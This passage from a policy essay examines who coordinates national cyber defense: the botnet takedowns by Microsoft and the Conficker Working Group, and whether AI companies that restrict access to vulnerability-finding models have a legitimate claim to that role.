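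| Arrangement | Who convenes | Who decides | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | CISA | Each member, on what it shares and repairs | Any member |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | CERT/CC on disclosure; software makers on patches | AI companies, software makers and infrastructure operators |
| Industry 100 | The NCSC | The NCSC, on whom it accepts and their work | Employers |
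| Anthropic's verification program | Anthropic | Anthropic on access; members on what they find in their own systems | Anthropic and applicants |

### Whether the state coordinates the companies

The US government does not make its own equivalent of Mythos, so Gold Eagle's search for flaws depends partly on models that private companies supply. The same order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the most capable models where appropriate. CISA can introduce a hospital to Anthropic or OpenAI, but the company decides whether to grant access and, if no one pays for that access, whether to subsidize it.

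The order gives officials a way to influence who gets early access to powerful models. Under the order, the NSA's director determines which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory license. The Internet Governance Project calls this arrangement unnecessary gatekeeping that would slow defenders down, while the Congressional Research Service sees a risk that developers will decline to take part and leave gaps.

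Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. The June export controls served as a warning, and Anthropic already involves US officials in admissions to its top tier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that the government was working with industry to get models into critical sectors quickly. The government built its policy in response to Anthropic's actions. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, quotes Cairncross as saying that "the Mythos moment" had "crystallized" the administration's work.

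For now, the state depends on the companies more than it coordinates them. It has strong powers to interrupt their programs but few ways to direct the daily work of choosing members, scanning code and timing reports. Officials can stop Anthropic from giving its best model to a hospital's supplier, but the order does not let them require Anthropic to provide it.

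## Botnet takedowns by Microsoft and other private groups

Private groups organized defenses across whole countries long before the frontier AI companies did, and much of that work targeted botnets. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They use it to send spam, steal bank passwords or flood websites with traffic, usually without the owners noticing.

Suppose a bookkeeper's PC becomes part of a botnet. Malware on it regularly contacts a domain name the criminals own to reach the server that holds their instructions. Defenders can get that server disconnected, or take over the domain name and point it to their own server, known as a sinkhole. The PC then contacts the sinkhole, so the defenders can see its internet address and ask the bookkeeper's internet provider to warn her. Neither method removes the malware, so the criminals can regain control of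 the PC if they find another way to reach it.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. In January 2009, a security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

Every day, machines infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. Conficker's author needed to register only one to send new instructions, so defenders had to block all 250. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) gives the fullest account of how they did this. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study, which is based on interviews with 15 members of the working group.

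The security firm FireEye had already tried to block a spam botnet called Srizbi by registering its domain names before the criminals could, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control. To block Conficker, Microsoft went to the registries, the organizations that run domain endings such as .com and .biz. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, waived its registration fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before. Companies, researchers and registries announced the Conficker Working Group in February 2009. The group sent the traffic it captured to Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as neutral.

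The malware's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under 116 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. Most agreed, and on April 1, when the new version began generating the names, the group blocked every one.

The members considered this their greatest success, because they believed it kept the author from controlling the botnet. But the author still reached infected machines twice. Nearly a million machines moved to the new version in March, partly because the group overlooked two or three names. A week after April 1, the author used direct connections between infected machines to install a spam program called Waledac and fake security software on some of them. The author sent no further updates before the study was completed in 2010,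 and nobody knows whether the group's work was the reason.

The group also left at least five million computers infected. Members called the cleanup an "absolute failure", though one thought it had never been a realistic goal. Volunteers wore themselves out on a single threat, and one member suspected that another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

Some of the domain names Conficker generated already had owners. One led to a Southwest Airlines site, which millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed on March 13 if the airline had not redirected the domain to the group's sinkhole. The group sometimes closed legitimate sites by mistake and quickly returned them to their owners. This was rare according to the study, but the interviews for it were with members of the group, not the owners of the sites.

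Governments had little to do with this work. Members had many personal contacts at US agencies, including the FBI, but the group had few formal ones, and staff from US-CERT, the federal response team, joined its mailing list only in mid-March. The government did fund research at SRI International that helped the group work out which domain names Conficker would generate, so one member was too harsh in describing the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Most members who discussed the subject said they gave the government information and got none back. Some found their own research repeated word for word, without credit, in classified briefings.

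About a dozen largely self-selected people made the Conficker Working Group's main decisions. New members usually joined through people they knew, and one researcher who joined late said that "nobody invited us". The group was therefore a de facto coordinator, and it chose members in the same informal way that Anthropic did in April 2026.

### How Microsoft obtains a court order

Dittrich (2015) noted in *Taking Down Botnets* that many private takedowns had used only technical means, with no legal process, accepted code of conduct or outside review. In 2010 Microsoft instead began going to court to take down botnets, partly because companies that host criminals' servers in the United States generally want a court order before they disconnect them.

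Microsoft's investigators map the domain names and server addresses that a botnet's operators use. The company then files a civil suit against the operators, usually naming them as "John Does" because it doesn't know who they are.

Microsoft has to show that the operators wronged the company itself, even though most infected computers belong to its customers. It cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids breaking into computers, and claims trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone else's movable property. It has also argued that criminals misuse its trademarks when they imitate its products or corrupt Windows. In *Response to “How Microsoft Appointed Itself Sheriff of the Internet” (Part 1)*, Dittrich traces the use of civil courts partly to trademark law, which encourages owners to pursue counterfeiters and lets them seize goods. These claims let Microsoft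 target a wider range of botnets than prosecutors could. In 2021 the Justice Department could get similar orders only against botnets engaged in fraud or illegal wiretapping, according to *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021).

Microsoft asks the judge for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, because a warning would give them time to move their servers. The order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, requires registries to transfer the domain names to Microsoft, or hosting companies to disconnect the servers. Once Microsoft controls the names, infected machines contact its sinkhole, and Microsoft can share the machines' IP addresses with internet providers and national response teams.

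Microsoft notifies the defendants only after this, often through the email addresses they used to rent their servers. The court holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which extends the order while the case continues. The defendants almost never appear. Microsoft keeps trying to identify them, sometimes for months, and then asks for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond.

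### What the judge can check

Before granting an injunction, a US judge considers whether Microsoft is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, whether that harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the defendants, and whether the order serves the public. The judge also requires a bond, which is money set aside to compensate anyone the court has wrongly restrained.

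Law professors Lubin and Marinotti doubt that judges can answer these questions well when they hear from only one side. They cite the bonds in Microsoft's botnet cases, which ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, as a sign that judges underestimate the possible damage. They also object that Microsoft uses temporary orders to get permanent results, since the criminals' network is gone before anyone can contest the order.

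Microsoft's side replied in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023). Amy Hogan-Burney was then a general manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and George Ramsey is a lawyer who litigates such cases. They say that judges question witnesses, study sworn evidence and limit their orders, and that defendants who don't appear have still had a chance to be heard. They consider the bonds large enough because the orders cover equipment that only criminals use. They also point out that federal judges regularly decide technical disputes about cancer drugs and nuclear physics.

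That comparison helps Microsoft less than it seems to, because a company in a drug patent dispute usually faces an opponent whose experts look for mistakes in its evidence. When nobody appears in court for a botnet's operators, nobody has the same reason to check whether each address on Microsoft's list is malicious, whether a narrower order would work, or whether trespass law covers the case. Later judges may rely on these uncontested orders. In the TrickBot case, the order also let Microsoft send hosting companies new addresses as the criminals moved, without the judge approving each addition.

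Lubin and Marinotti suggest that courts appoint independent experts, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can. They would also let hosting companies speak for their customers. A judge could order the company to keep the case secret to avoid warning the criminals.

### How soon the criminals came back

Microsoft's first target was Waledac, the spam program that Conficker's author had spread the year before. The table compares that case with three later ones. The numbers in the third column measure different things, so they do not show which botnet was largest.

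| Target | What Microsoft and its partners cut off | Reported reach | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | 277 domains | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Kelihos, a botnet with suspected ties to Waledac, appeared within a year |
| Citadel, 2013 | About 4,000 domains used by 1,462 botnets | Five million people | Microsoft said it had disrupted 88 percent of the botnets |
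| TrickBot, 2020 | 120 of 128 servers | More than a million devices since 2016 | New attacks by January 2021 |
| Lumma, 2025 | 2,300 domains | 394,000 Windows computers | Close to its earlier level by July 2025 |

Lubin and Marinotti write that Microsoft identified about 61,000 bots in the TrickBot case. In Microsoft's announcement, that figure was the number of malware samples it had analyzed, so the table lists Microsoft's estimate of infected devices instead.

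TrickBot returned even though Microsoft had kept attacking its replacement servers and US Cyber Command had reportedly run a separate operation against it. Its operators still had their software, their customers and some infected machines.

The Lumma case involved even more partners. Lumma's makers rented the program to other criminals, who used it to steal passwords and bank details. Microsoft filed suit on May 13, 2025, according to its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*, and a federal court in Georgia granted the order. SecurityWeek reported that the Justice Department took Lumma's control panel while European and Japanese investigators pursued servers abroad. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 of the 2,300 domains to its sinkhole. SecurityWeek wrote that the operation effectively destroyed Lumma's infrastructure, but about two months later Trend Micro found that attacks had almost returned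 to their old level.

In one 2008 takedown, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that many spammers used. Spam fell by nearly three-quarters and stayed low for months, according to eWeek's *Joint International Effort Disrupts Beebone Botnet*. Researchers have little systematic evidence about how typical that was. Shirazi (2015) used web searches to assemble a database of only 19 takedowns. A supporter of takedowns quoted in Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* conceded that "the jury is still out" on whether they reduced the number of botnets. He saw more value in cleaning infected computers and building partnerships.

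Microsoft now argues for steady pressure on the whole criminal market. Microsoft (2026) explained that before it moved against Tycoon 2FA, a service for stealing logins, in March 2026, it had spent 18 months attacking several services that criminals used together. One of these was RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters. Microsoft obtained a British court order against RedVDS in January, the company's first civil action outside the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Attacking several suppliers at once could raise criminals' costs even if they eventually find replacements. But Microsoft has set no public target for reducing crime, so it could describe almost any takedown as progress.

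In June 2026 Microsoft and the German federal police shut down 200 servers and cut off criminals' access to 18,000 victims' computers, according to Tageblatt's *Schlag gegen Hacker* (2026). Investigators used AI and a new US law in the operation, both for the first time.

Microsoft's next major court action, on October 14, targeted three services that sell criminals ready-made phishing websites and messages, so it was not strictly a botnet takedown. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* that the services had sent Microsoft's customers more than 750 million messages since January. Microsoft worked with Japan's police and Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, to obtain a US court order. Antipov (2026) reported in *100000 доменов под блокировку. Microsoft ударила по китайскоязычному рынку киберпреступности*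 that 100,000 domains were to be blocked, about 43 times as many as in the Lumma case.

### When Microsoft hit the wrong targets

Other defenders were among the first to complain about Microsoft's takedowns. In 2012, after Microsoft seized domains used by Zeus, the Dutch security firm Fox-IT accused it of using Fox-IT's data and obstructing investigations. CircleID (2012) reported that critics also accused Microsoft of exposing the online aliases of undercover investigators.

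The same problem recurred on a larger scale in June 2013, when Microsoft seized domains used by Citadel, a program that stole bank passwords. Along with the criminals' domains, Microsoft took many that security researchers had already taken over and were using as sinkholes. Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss monitoring project abuse.ch, said he had lost more than 300 domains. He estimated that researchers had controlled about 1,000 of the 4,000 domains on Microsoft's list, or about a quarter.

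Hüssy's project had been passing the addresses of infected machines to the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that warned network owners and national response teams. The seizure stopped that supply of addresses. Hüssy also objected that Microsoft's servers were sending new settings to infected machines around the world without the machine owners' consent. The settings let the machines reach antivirus websites that Citadel had blocked, which probably helped many owners. But a US court had approved changes to computers in countries where it had no authority.

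CircleID (2014) judged that the Zeus and Citadel seizures had upset researchers, and possibly police, without harming the general public. That changed on June 30, 2014, when Microsoft took control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company in Nevada. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing, which lets someone check a home security camera from work, for example. Criminals also used the service to stay in contact with infected machines.

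Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious names under No-IP's domains. It planned to block those and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the volume. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Lubin and Marinotti, said that nearly five million innocent names stopped working. The court had granted the order without hearing from No-IP, which could have warned the judge about the amount of traffic. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem by the next morning, while No-IP reported outages for several days. Microsoft returned the domains that week.

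The companies settled on July 9 and kept the terms private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft paid No-IP. Microsoft said it regretted any inconvenience to No-IP's customers, but neither company announced compensation for them. The bond probably didn't help these customers either, because they were not parties to the case. Even the largest bond in Microsoft's botnet cases would have come to about five cents per name.

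Hogan-Burney and Ramsey describe the outage as brief and blame the way Microsoft carried out the order, not the order itself. They say Microsoft could not warn the provider, No-IP, because it seemed to be cooperating with the criminals. But in the 2014 settlement, Microsoft said it was confident that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. That statement contradicts the suspicion that justified secrecy, which a hearing with both sides might have corrected.

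Microsoft now checks its plans with governments and other companies before filing a case, and asks trusted security experts to confirm the threat and the list of domains. These checks should prevent another error like the Citadel one. However, Microsoft chooses the experts, and a company in No-IP's position might still hear nothing until the order arrives.

### Public work in private hands

In *Public-Private Cybersecurity*, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr (2017) treated these takedowns as part of a wider pattern. She argued that the United States had, without planning to, developed a system in which companies do work normally expected of a government. Microsoft, for example, decides which criminal networks to pursue, while the government sometimes acts like a market participant, as when it buys information about software flaws. Eichensehr found the same mixture of roles in repairing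 vulnerabilities, identifying the states behind attacks, and defending private networks against foreign governments.

Legal scholars have usually studied privatization in which a government hires a company, for example to run a prison, and can require fairness and openness in the contract. Nobody hired Microsoft to pursue botnets, so no contract could impose those requirements. Eichensehr therefore looked for separate safeguards for each kind of private cybersecurity work instead of one rule for all of it. Her analysis fits the frontier AI companies well, since they began finding flaws in other organizations' software on their own initiative.

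Hogan-Burney and Ramsey were replying to Lubin and Marinotti, but their argument also answers Eichensehr's description of this work as quasi-governmental. They see Microsoft as an injured company using the courts like any other, and they argue that victims cannot wait years for governments to build something better. They regard cybercriminals as "strategic competitors" who use illegal means to take Microsoft's customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don't Wait for Governments to Lead* goes further and argues that companies are probably better placed than governments to pressure those who let botnets survive.

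Microsoft's right to sue allows it to act against botnets, but is not a reason for it to set national priorities. Few companies can afford to do this work. CSIS's *Civil Takedowns* describes a public goods problem, much like the one that ISACs face, because one company pays for a takedown and everyone benefits. The companies that do pay can choose to target criminals who harm their own customers, so they might never pursue a botnet that mainly infects equipment at small waterworks.

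Takedowns at least go before a judge, whose approval Microsoft needs because it wants control of other people's domains and servers. Anthropic and OpenAI can reject an applicant without a court's permission because they are deciding who may use their own models. But losing access to Mythos during an attack could do as much damage to a company that makes control panels for waterworks as losing its domain name.

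The courts did not prevent the errors in the Citadel and No-IP cases, but they required Microsoft to swear to its evidence and post a bond, and the proceedings created a record that critics could later examine. No-IP could read the accusations against it and ask the judge to change the order. A company that Anthropic cuts off can ask Anthropic to reconsider, but Anthropic's published rules do not require it to prove its suspicions to anyone else.

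The Conficker Working Group also made its decisions without a judge. But it could block a domain name only if the registry agreed, and some country registries later stopped cooperating because of the cost or doubts about their own laws. Anthropic and OpenAI control access to their models, so they can refuse an applicant without anyone else's cooperation.

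## Whether AI companies have a legitimate claim to the role

Anthropic and OpenAI have no legal mandate to organize other people's defenses, but that alone doesn't make it wrong for them to do so. The Conficker Working Group had no mandate either. Owning the models is also not enough to make their role legitimate. A company can normally choose its customers because those it turns away can buy elsewhere. A hospital that can't get a comparable tool elsewhere has more reason to question the company's right to choose.

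### Consent, procedure and results

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) describes three possible sources of legitimacy, two of them taken from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in making the rules, directly or through representatives, and is close to the older idea of consent of the governed. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve people's problems. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether, in the process between input and output, decision-makers answer for what they do, outsiders can get information, and affected groups get a hearing.

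A waterworks might have a vote on who gets early warnings (input legitimacy), receive reasons when it is refused a warning (throughput legitimacy), or become harder to attack (output legitimacy). It can have any of these without the others. Scharpf considered both input and output necessary, but he based his case for the European Union's legitimacy mainly on output because Europeans lack a strong common identity. The people affected by Anthropic's decisions have even less in common.

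In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed a standard for institutions without voters, such as the World Trade Organization. They define legitimacy as a right to rule. People have reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even before judging whether each rule is good. An institution doesn't have to be perfectly just to be legitimate. The table applies their main tests to Anthropic's program.

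| Test | What it requires | Anthropic's program |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent serious injustice, above all no violations of basic human rights | No public evidence of a violation |
| Comparative benefit | Benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed | Probably met in April 2026; harder to judge as alternatives appear |
| Institutional integrity | Conduct that matches the institution's stated procedures and goals | Mostly met, though few of the open-source flaws it reported have known patches |
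| Broad transparency | Information that lets outsiders challenge the institution's goals and standards | Partly met: Anthropic publishes totals and admission rules, but not how it estimated the harm behind its June choices |

An institution's claim is stronger the more of the first three tests it meets. Transparency matters because outsiders often need it to check whether an institution meets the other tests, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. Anthropic has a good reason to hide details of unpatched flaws, but that reason does not justify hiding how it decides whose security matters most.

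Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states to be legitimate. They were writing about institutions that states create, so this condition fits a company less well. European governments' requests for access to Mythos do not amount to consent to Anthropic's role, because a government may want to use the model without accepting Anthropic's right to decide who gets it.

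### The argument from capability

Supporters of the companies can argue as follows:

1. Attackers would soon have AI models that find flaws quickly, so defenders needed help at once.
2. In April 2026, only Anthropic had a model good enough to give them a substantial head start.
3. Whoever alone can prevent a serious harm in time has the right to direct the effort.

Tews (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Tews cites Anthropic's decision in May to let partners share their findings, and argues that a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments. Anthropic acted quickly, but community banks outside the program had no say in the original rule.

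The philosopher David Estlund argues that ability alone doesn't give anyone authority over others. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he called the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct about what the law should be gave people the right to make it, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else whenever Catholic views were correct. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the expert's claim, including people who are mistaken about the issue itself.

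The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is a better reason for ruling than belonging to the larger group. He also suspected that Estlund's test relied on the value of democracy, which it was meant to defend. But even if Caplan is right, Anthropic's expertise covers only part of the job. Its engineers know how to find flaws and how dangerous a model is, but they have no special knowledge of whether a children's hospital or a port should get help first.

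*Authority and Expertise* adds the condition that an expert's authority should correct a weakness in other people's judgment without introducing a similar one. A hospital that ranked applicants would probably favor itself, but an AI company that ranks them may have a similar bias toward its customers.

The companies' best reply is that there was an emergency. Estlund says in *On Bosses* (2006) that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. For example, a doctor who comes upon a car crash may direct the bystanders, and few reasonable people would object. But her authority covers only the care of the injured and ends when the ambulance arrives. On this view, Anthropic had a good claim to choose its first partners quickly and explain itself later, but the emergency cannot justify the same discretion indefinitely.

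### The argument from consent

A second argument relies on agreement instead of expertise:

1. Partners joined the programs freely and accepted the companies' terms.
2. Anyone who freely accepts an organization's rules gives it the right to apply those rules to them.

Consent is a good basis for an AI company's authority over the members of its program. JPMorganChase could have refused Anthropic's invitation, so it has reason to keep to the terms it accepted. But its agreement cannot bind anyone else. The bank's customers didn't choose the program, nor did the smaller banks that had to wait for its warnings. Three volunteers who maintain an image library might receive a stream of reports from Anthropic without having joined the program.

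Anthropic could reply that nobody asks maintainers for consent before sending them a report. Independent researchers have long searched open-source code, and Project Zero sets deadlines for vendors that never agreed to them. That is a fair defense of searching public code, but it means the companies cannot justify this work by consent and need another argument for it.

Buchanan and Keohane also say that consent confers legitimacy only when it is substantially voluntary. They doubt that a weak state joins the World Trade Organization freely if staying out would do it serious damage. A software maker that disliked Anthropic's terms in April faced a milder form of this problem, because no other model was as good. OpenAI now offers approved defenders its own specialized cyber models, so a software maker that refuses Anthropic's terms loses less. Competition therefore makes members' consent more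 voluntary, but it also weakens the claim that only one company could do the job.

### The argument from results

The third argument asks what the programs achieved:

1. The programs led organizations to find and repair flaws that they would otherwise have missed.
2. Those repairs protect people inside and outside the programs.
3. An institution that leaves people better off than the available alternatives has a right to continue.

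There is good evidence that the program improved discovery. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms suggests that access more than doubled the number of flaws partners published, and a hospital outside the program benefits as soon as it installs a partner's patch. The work was therefore worth doing, but these results don't show that Anthropic had to control it. If a government had bought Mythos for the same organizations, they would probably have found many of the same flaws. The number of flaws published also doesn't measure who benefits, since a program could make web browsers much safer while leaving most waterworks as they were.

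However, nobody offered that government program in April. Gold Eagle began only in July and has published no comparable results. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite serious defects if the alternatives are worse and it has the means and will to improve. By that standard, the results gave Anthropic a reasonable provisional claim. The claim will weaken if a public body shows it can do the same work, or if Anthropic fails to correct known problems.

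### The argument from default

The last argument starts from the government's failure to act:

1. Somebody has to coordinate repairs when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.
2. The state, which should have done this, was absent.
3. When the responsible body does not act, another may take its place.

Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that Anthropic is in practice "behaving like a regulator". She says the AI companies may not want this authority, but somebody has to exercise it. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University agree that companies filled a gap left by cuts to CISA, but argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that government should take back the lead. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but many of the hardest problems involve recovering from attacks and installing patches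 on fragile systems that must run continuously.

Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. On this view, Anthropic does not have a duty to defend every hospital just because it could help. The warning also weakens the argument that a company may take on the coordinating role by default. The government's absence may permit a company to help, but the company needs a further justification to make decisions for everyone else.

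The US government was already somewhat involved in the spring. CEPA reported that the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organizations and that the NSA was already using it. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). US officials now help review applications for Anthropic's top tier. The argument from default therefore largely no longer applies to decisions in the United States about who gets the strongest models. It remains stronger for open-source repairs, where the government has shown few results.

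The US government's return does not fill the gap for a hospital in Greece or Kenya, because the hospital's government has no model comparable to Mythos to offer and American officials are not accountable to its patients.

After the June export controls, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process. It asked that this process be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to the Internet Governance Project. An applicant that Anthropic rejects could reasonably ask that Anthropic's own process meet the same standard.

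### How far industry should lead

People who want industry to lead disagree about how it should do so. Tews wants companies to move first and government to follow closely, setting minimum standards based on what the companies learn. Tews also wants government to make sure that today's leading companies are not the only ones allowed to compete. The Internet Governance Project prefers a decentralized defense, in which network operators and software makers test their own systems with many different models and follow shared norms for disclosure.

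Experience supports much of this. A bank knows better than a ministry which patch would break its payment system, and it loses money if thieves get in. Anthropic gave its partners a working tool months before the government opened Gold Eagle. The government's automated system for sharing threat information had been losing participants for years. The case for industry leadership is strong for searching code, checking flaws and developing tools.

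The argument from speed is weaker when it comes to deciding who gets access. Tews is right that attacks develop within hours, but admission rules can stay in place for months, which leaves time to consult the organizations they affect. The Internet Governance Project worries that powerful companies would influence a government gatekeeper, but powerful customers can influence a private one too. The group also says that Glasswing's "club governance" needs to evolve. Its argument supports broader access and more suppliers, which would give any single company less power over who gets access.

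### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI help create the danger they offer to reduce. Tews acknowledges this about Anthropic while praising its response. Both companies also sell the remedy, so they gain when customers believe that the threat is severe and that only the most advanced models can counter it. Free credits reduce the companies' immediate income, but a hospital that receives them can become a paying customer later.

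Some evidence of the threat comes from outside Anthropic. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Outside tests like this one let customers judge the danger without relying on the seller.

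The companies also have reasons to improve defense. Ji and Lohn mention the companies' reputations and dependence on open-source software. But Ji and Lohn argue that companies mainly want to limit liability and public anger, while a government should want to protect the whole country. A company might therefore do enough to avoid blame for a disaster and still leave a small waterworks exposed.

The companies' work for their own government creates another conflict. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes reports in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that would allow their models to run on classified systems. In August, a presidential memorandum ordered a program in which authorized private companies, under federal control, would hack foreign cybercriminal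 groups. The memorandum does not rule out the use of AI agents.

When a company supplies the NSA and also knows of flaws in foreign software, the NSA might benefit if the company delays reporting them. Anthropic's disclosure deadlines offer limited reassurance, because they start only when it reports a flaw, and it has a backlog of unreported ones. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic withheld a flaw to help the NSA, but a German software maker, for example, has no way to check.

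Giving the role to the US government would not remove this conflict, because the NSA also helps run Gold Eagle. But the government at least has a formal process for weighing disclosure against intelligence value.

Anthropic is accused of creating the hazard, but its defenders can reply that rivals would soon have built similar models anyway. The evidence mostly supports them. Mosk cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual lag for models that anyone can download at about eight months. Ji and Lohn mention early research suggesting that one downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, might already match the leading American models, but it scored 21.4 on the US government's test of how well models write attacks, less than half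 of Mythos Preview's score.

Defenders would therefore probably have faced a similar danger within about a year, perhaps from a developer that gave them no warning. This reduces Anthropic's share of the blame for the danger, though every developer can make the same excuse about the others. The conflict of interest remains, because it concerns what the company gains from its decisions now. The argument from capability is also limited, because a company whose rivals are months behind is indispensable only for those months.

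### Who was left out

The first Glasswing partners were mainly large US companies. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that Europe's banks and infrastructure use every day. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

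Commission officials traveled to San Francisco to negotiate access to Mythos. One difficulty was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model (heise online, *Anthropic opens Mythos*). Anthropic agreed around the start of June to let ENISA use the model, but the US export order soon cut the agency off, while some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview model (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The Commission's July action plan still relied on negotiating access to American models (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

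On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Selected partners had been using it for three months by then, and Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

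Anthropic could defend giving software makers access to Mythos before ENISA, because they can repair their own products and ENISA cannot. Each additional user also increases the risk that somebody will steal or misuse the model. A patch from Microsoft protects a European hospital whether or not any European agency has Mythos. Lack of access does the most harm to people whose software suppliers don't have it either.

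*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei built 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models, so Huawei cannot use Mythos to search the equipment these networks depend on for vulnerabilities. The ban may be justified, since Mythos can also write attacks, but it leaves African phone users less protected.

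Gorsky also argues that the program included no African government, operator or university, and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could have changed this. Anthropic never published a full membership list, so outsiders cannot confirm that every African organization was left out. Organizations can now apply without an invitation, but many would struggle to use the model well. Gorsky cites 2023 counts of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States.

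Ee and Kraprayoon see the same lack of capacity in American hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organizations run old systems and cannot match the salaries banks pay security staff. They have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce, but that may change as AI makes attacks cheaper. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments and companies to promote access as well as control it.

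One way to decide whom to help first is by reach, which favors cloud and security providers that each serve thousands of customers. Anthropic's June estimate of how many people an attack could affect mainly measured reach. Another way is by the severity of the consequences, which favors operators of power, water and transport whose failure would do the most damage. This test might put a water plant that takes days to repair ahead of a popular app.

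Opening applications to everyone is not enough for fairness if the weakest applicants cannot use what they receive. Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to turn the models into tools that a hospital can use, test them on digital copies of real systems, and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Ee and Kraprayoon think governments must coordinate such work, because security vendors earn little from small, varied customers and AI companies don't know enough about how hospitals operate. Since they wrote, Anthropic has announced on-site engineers and OpenAI has announced subsidies, which partly address their criticism.

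### One model, two hospital networks

Suppose a company has one restricted model and enough engineers to help only one hospital network for the next three months. Two networks, Lakeside and Hillside, ask for the model. Lakeside runs 40 city hospitals and has 30 security staff. Hillside runs eight rural hospitals with one part-time technician, and its patients have no other emergency room within two hours.

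If the company makes the choice, it may pick Lakeside, which can start immediately, keep the model secure and find flaws in software that Hillside also uses. Lakeside would also be the more valuable customer, and outsiders could not tell which of these reasons the company acted on.

A ministry might pick Hillside because its patients have nowhere else to go. Lakeside could then challenge the decision in court or complain to legislators. But the minister might be trying to win votes in Hillside's district, and officials could spend one of the three months deciding. A lottery would be quick and lobbying couldn't affect the result, but the choice wouldn't reflect either Hillside's greater need or Lakeside's greater ability to use the model.

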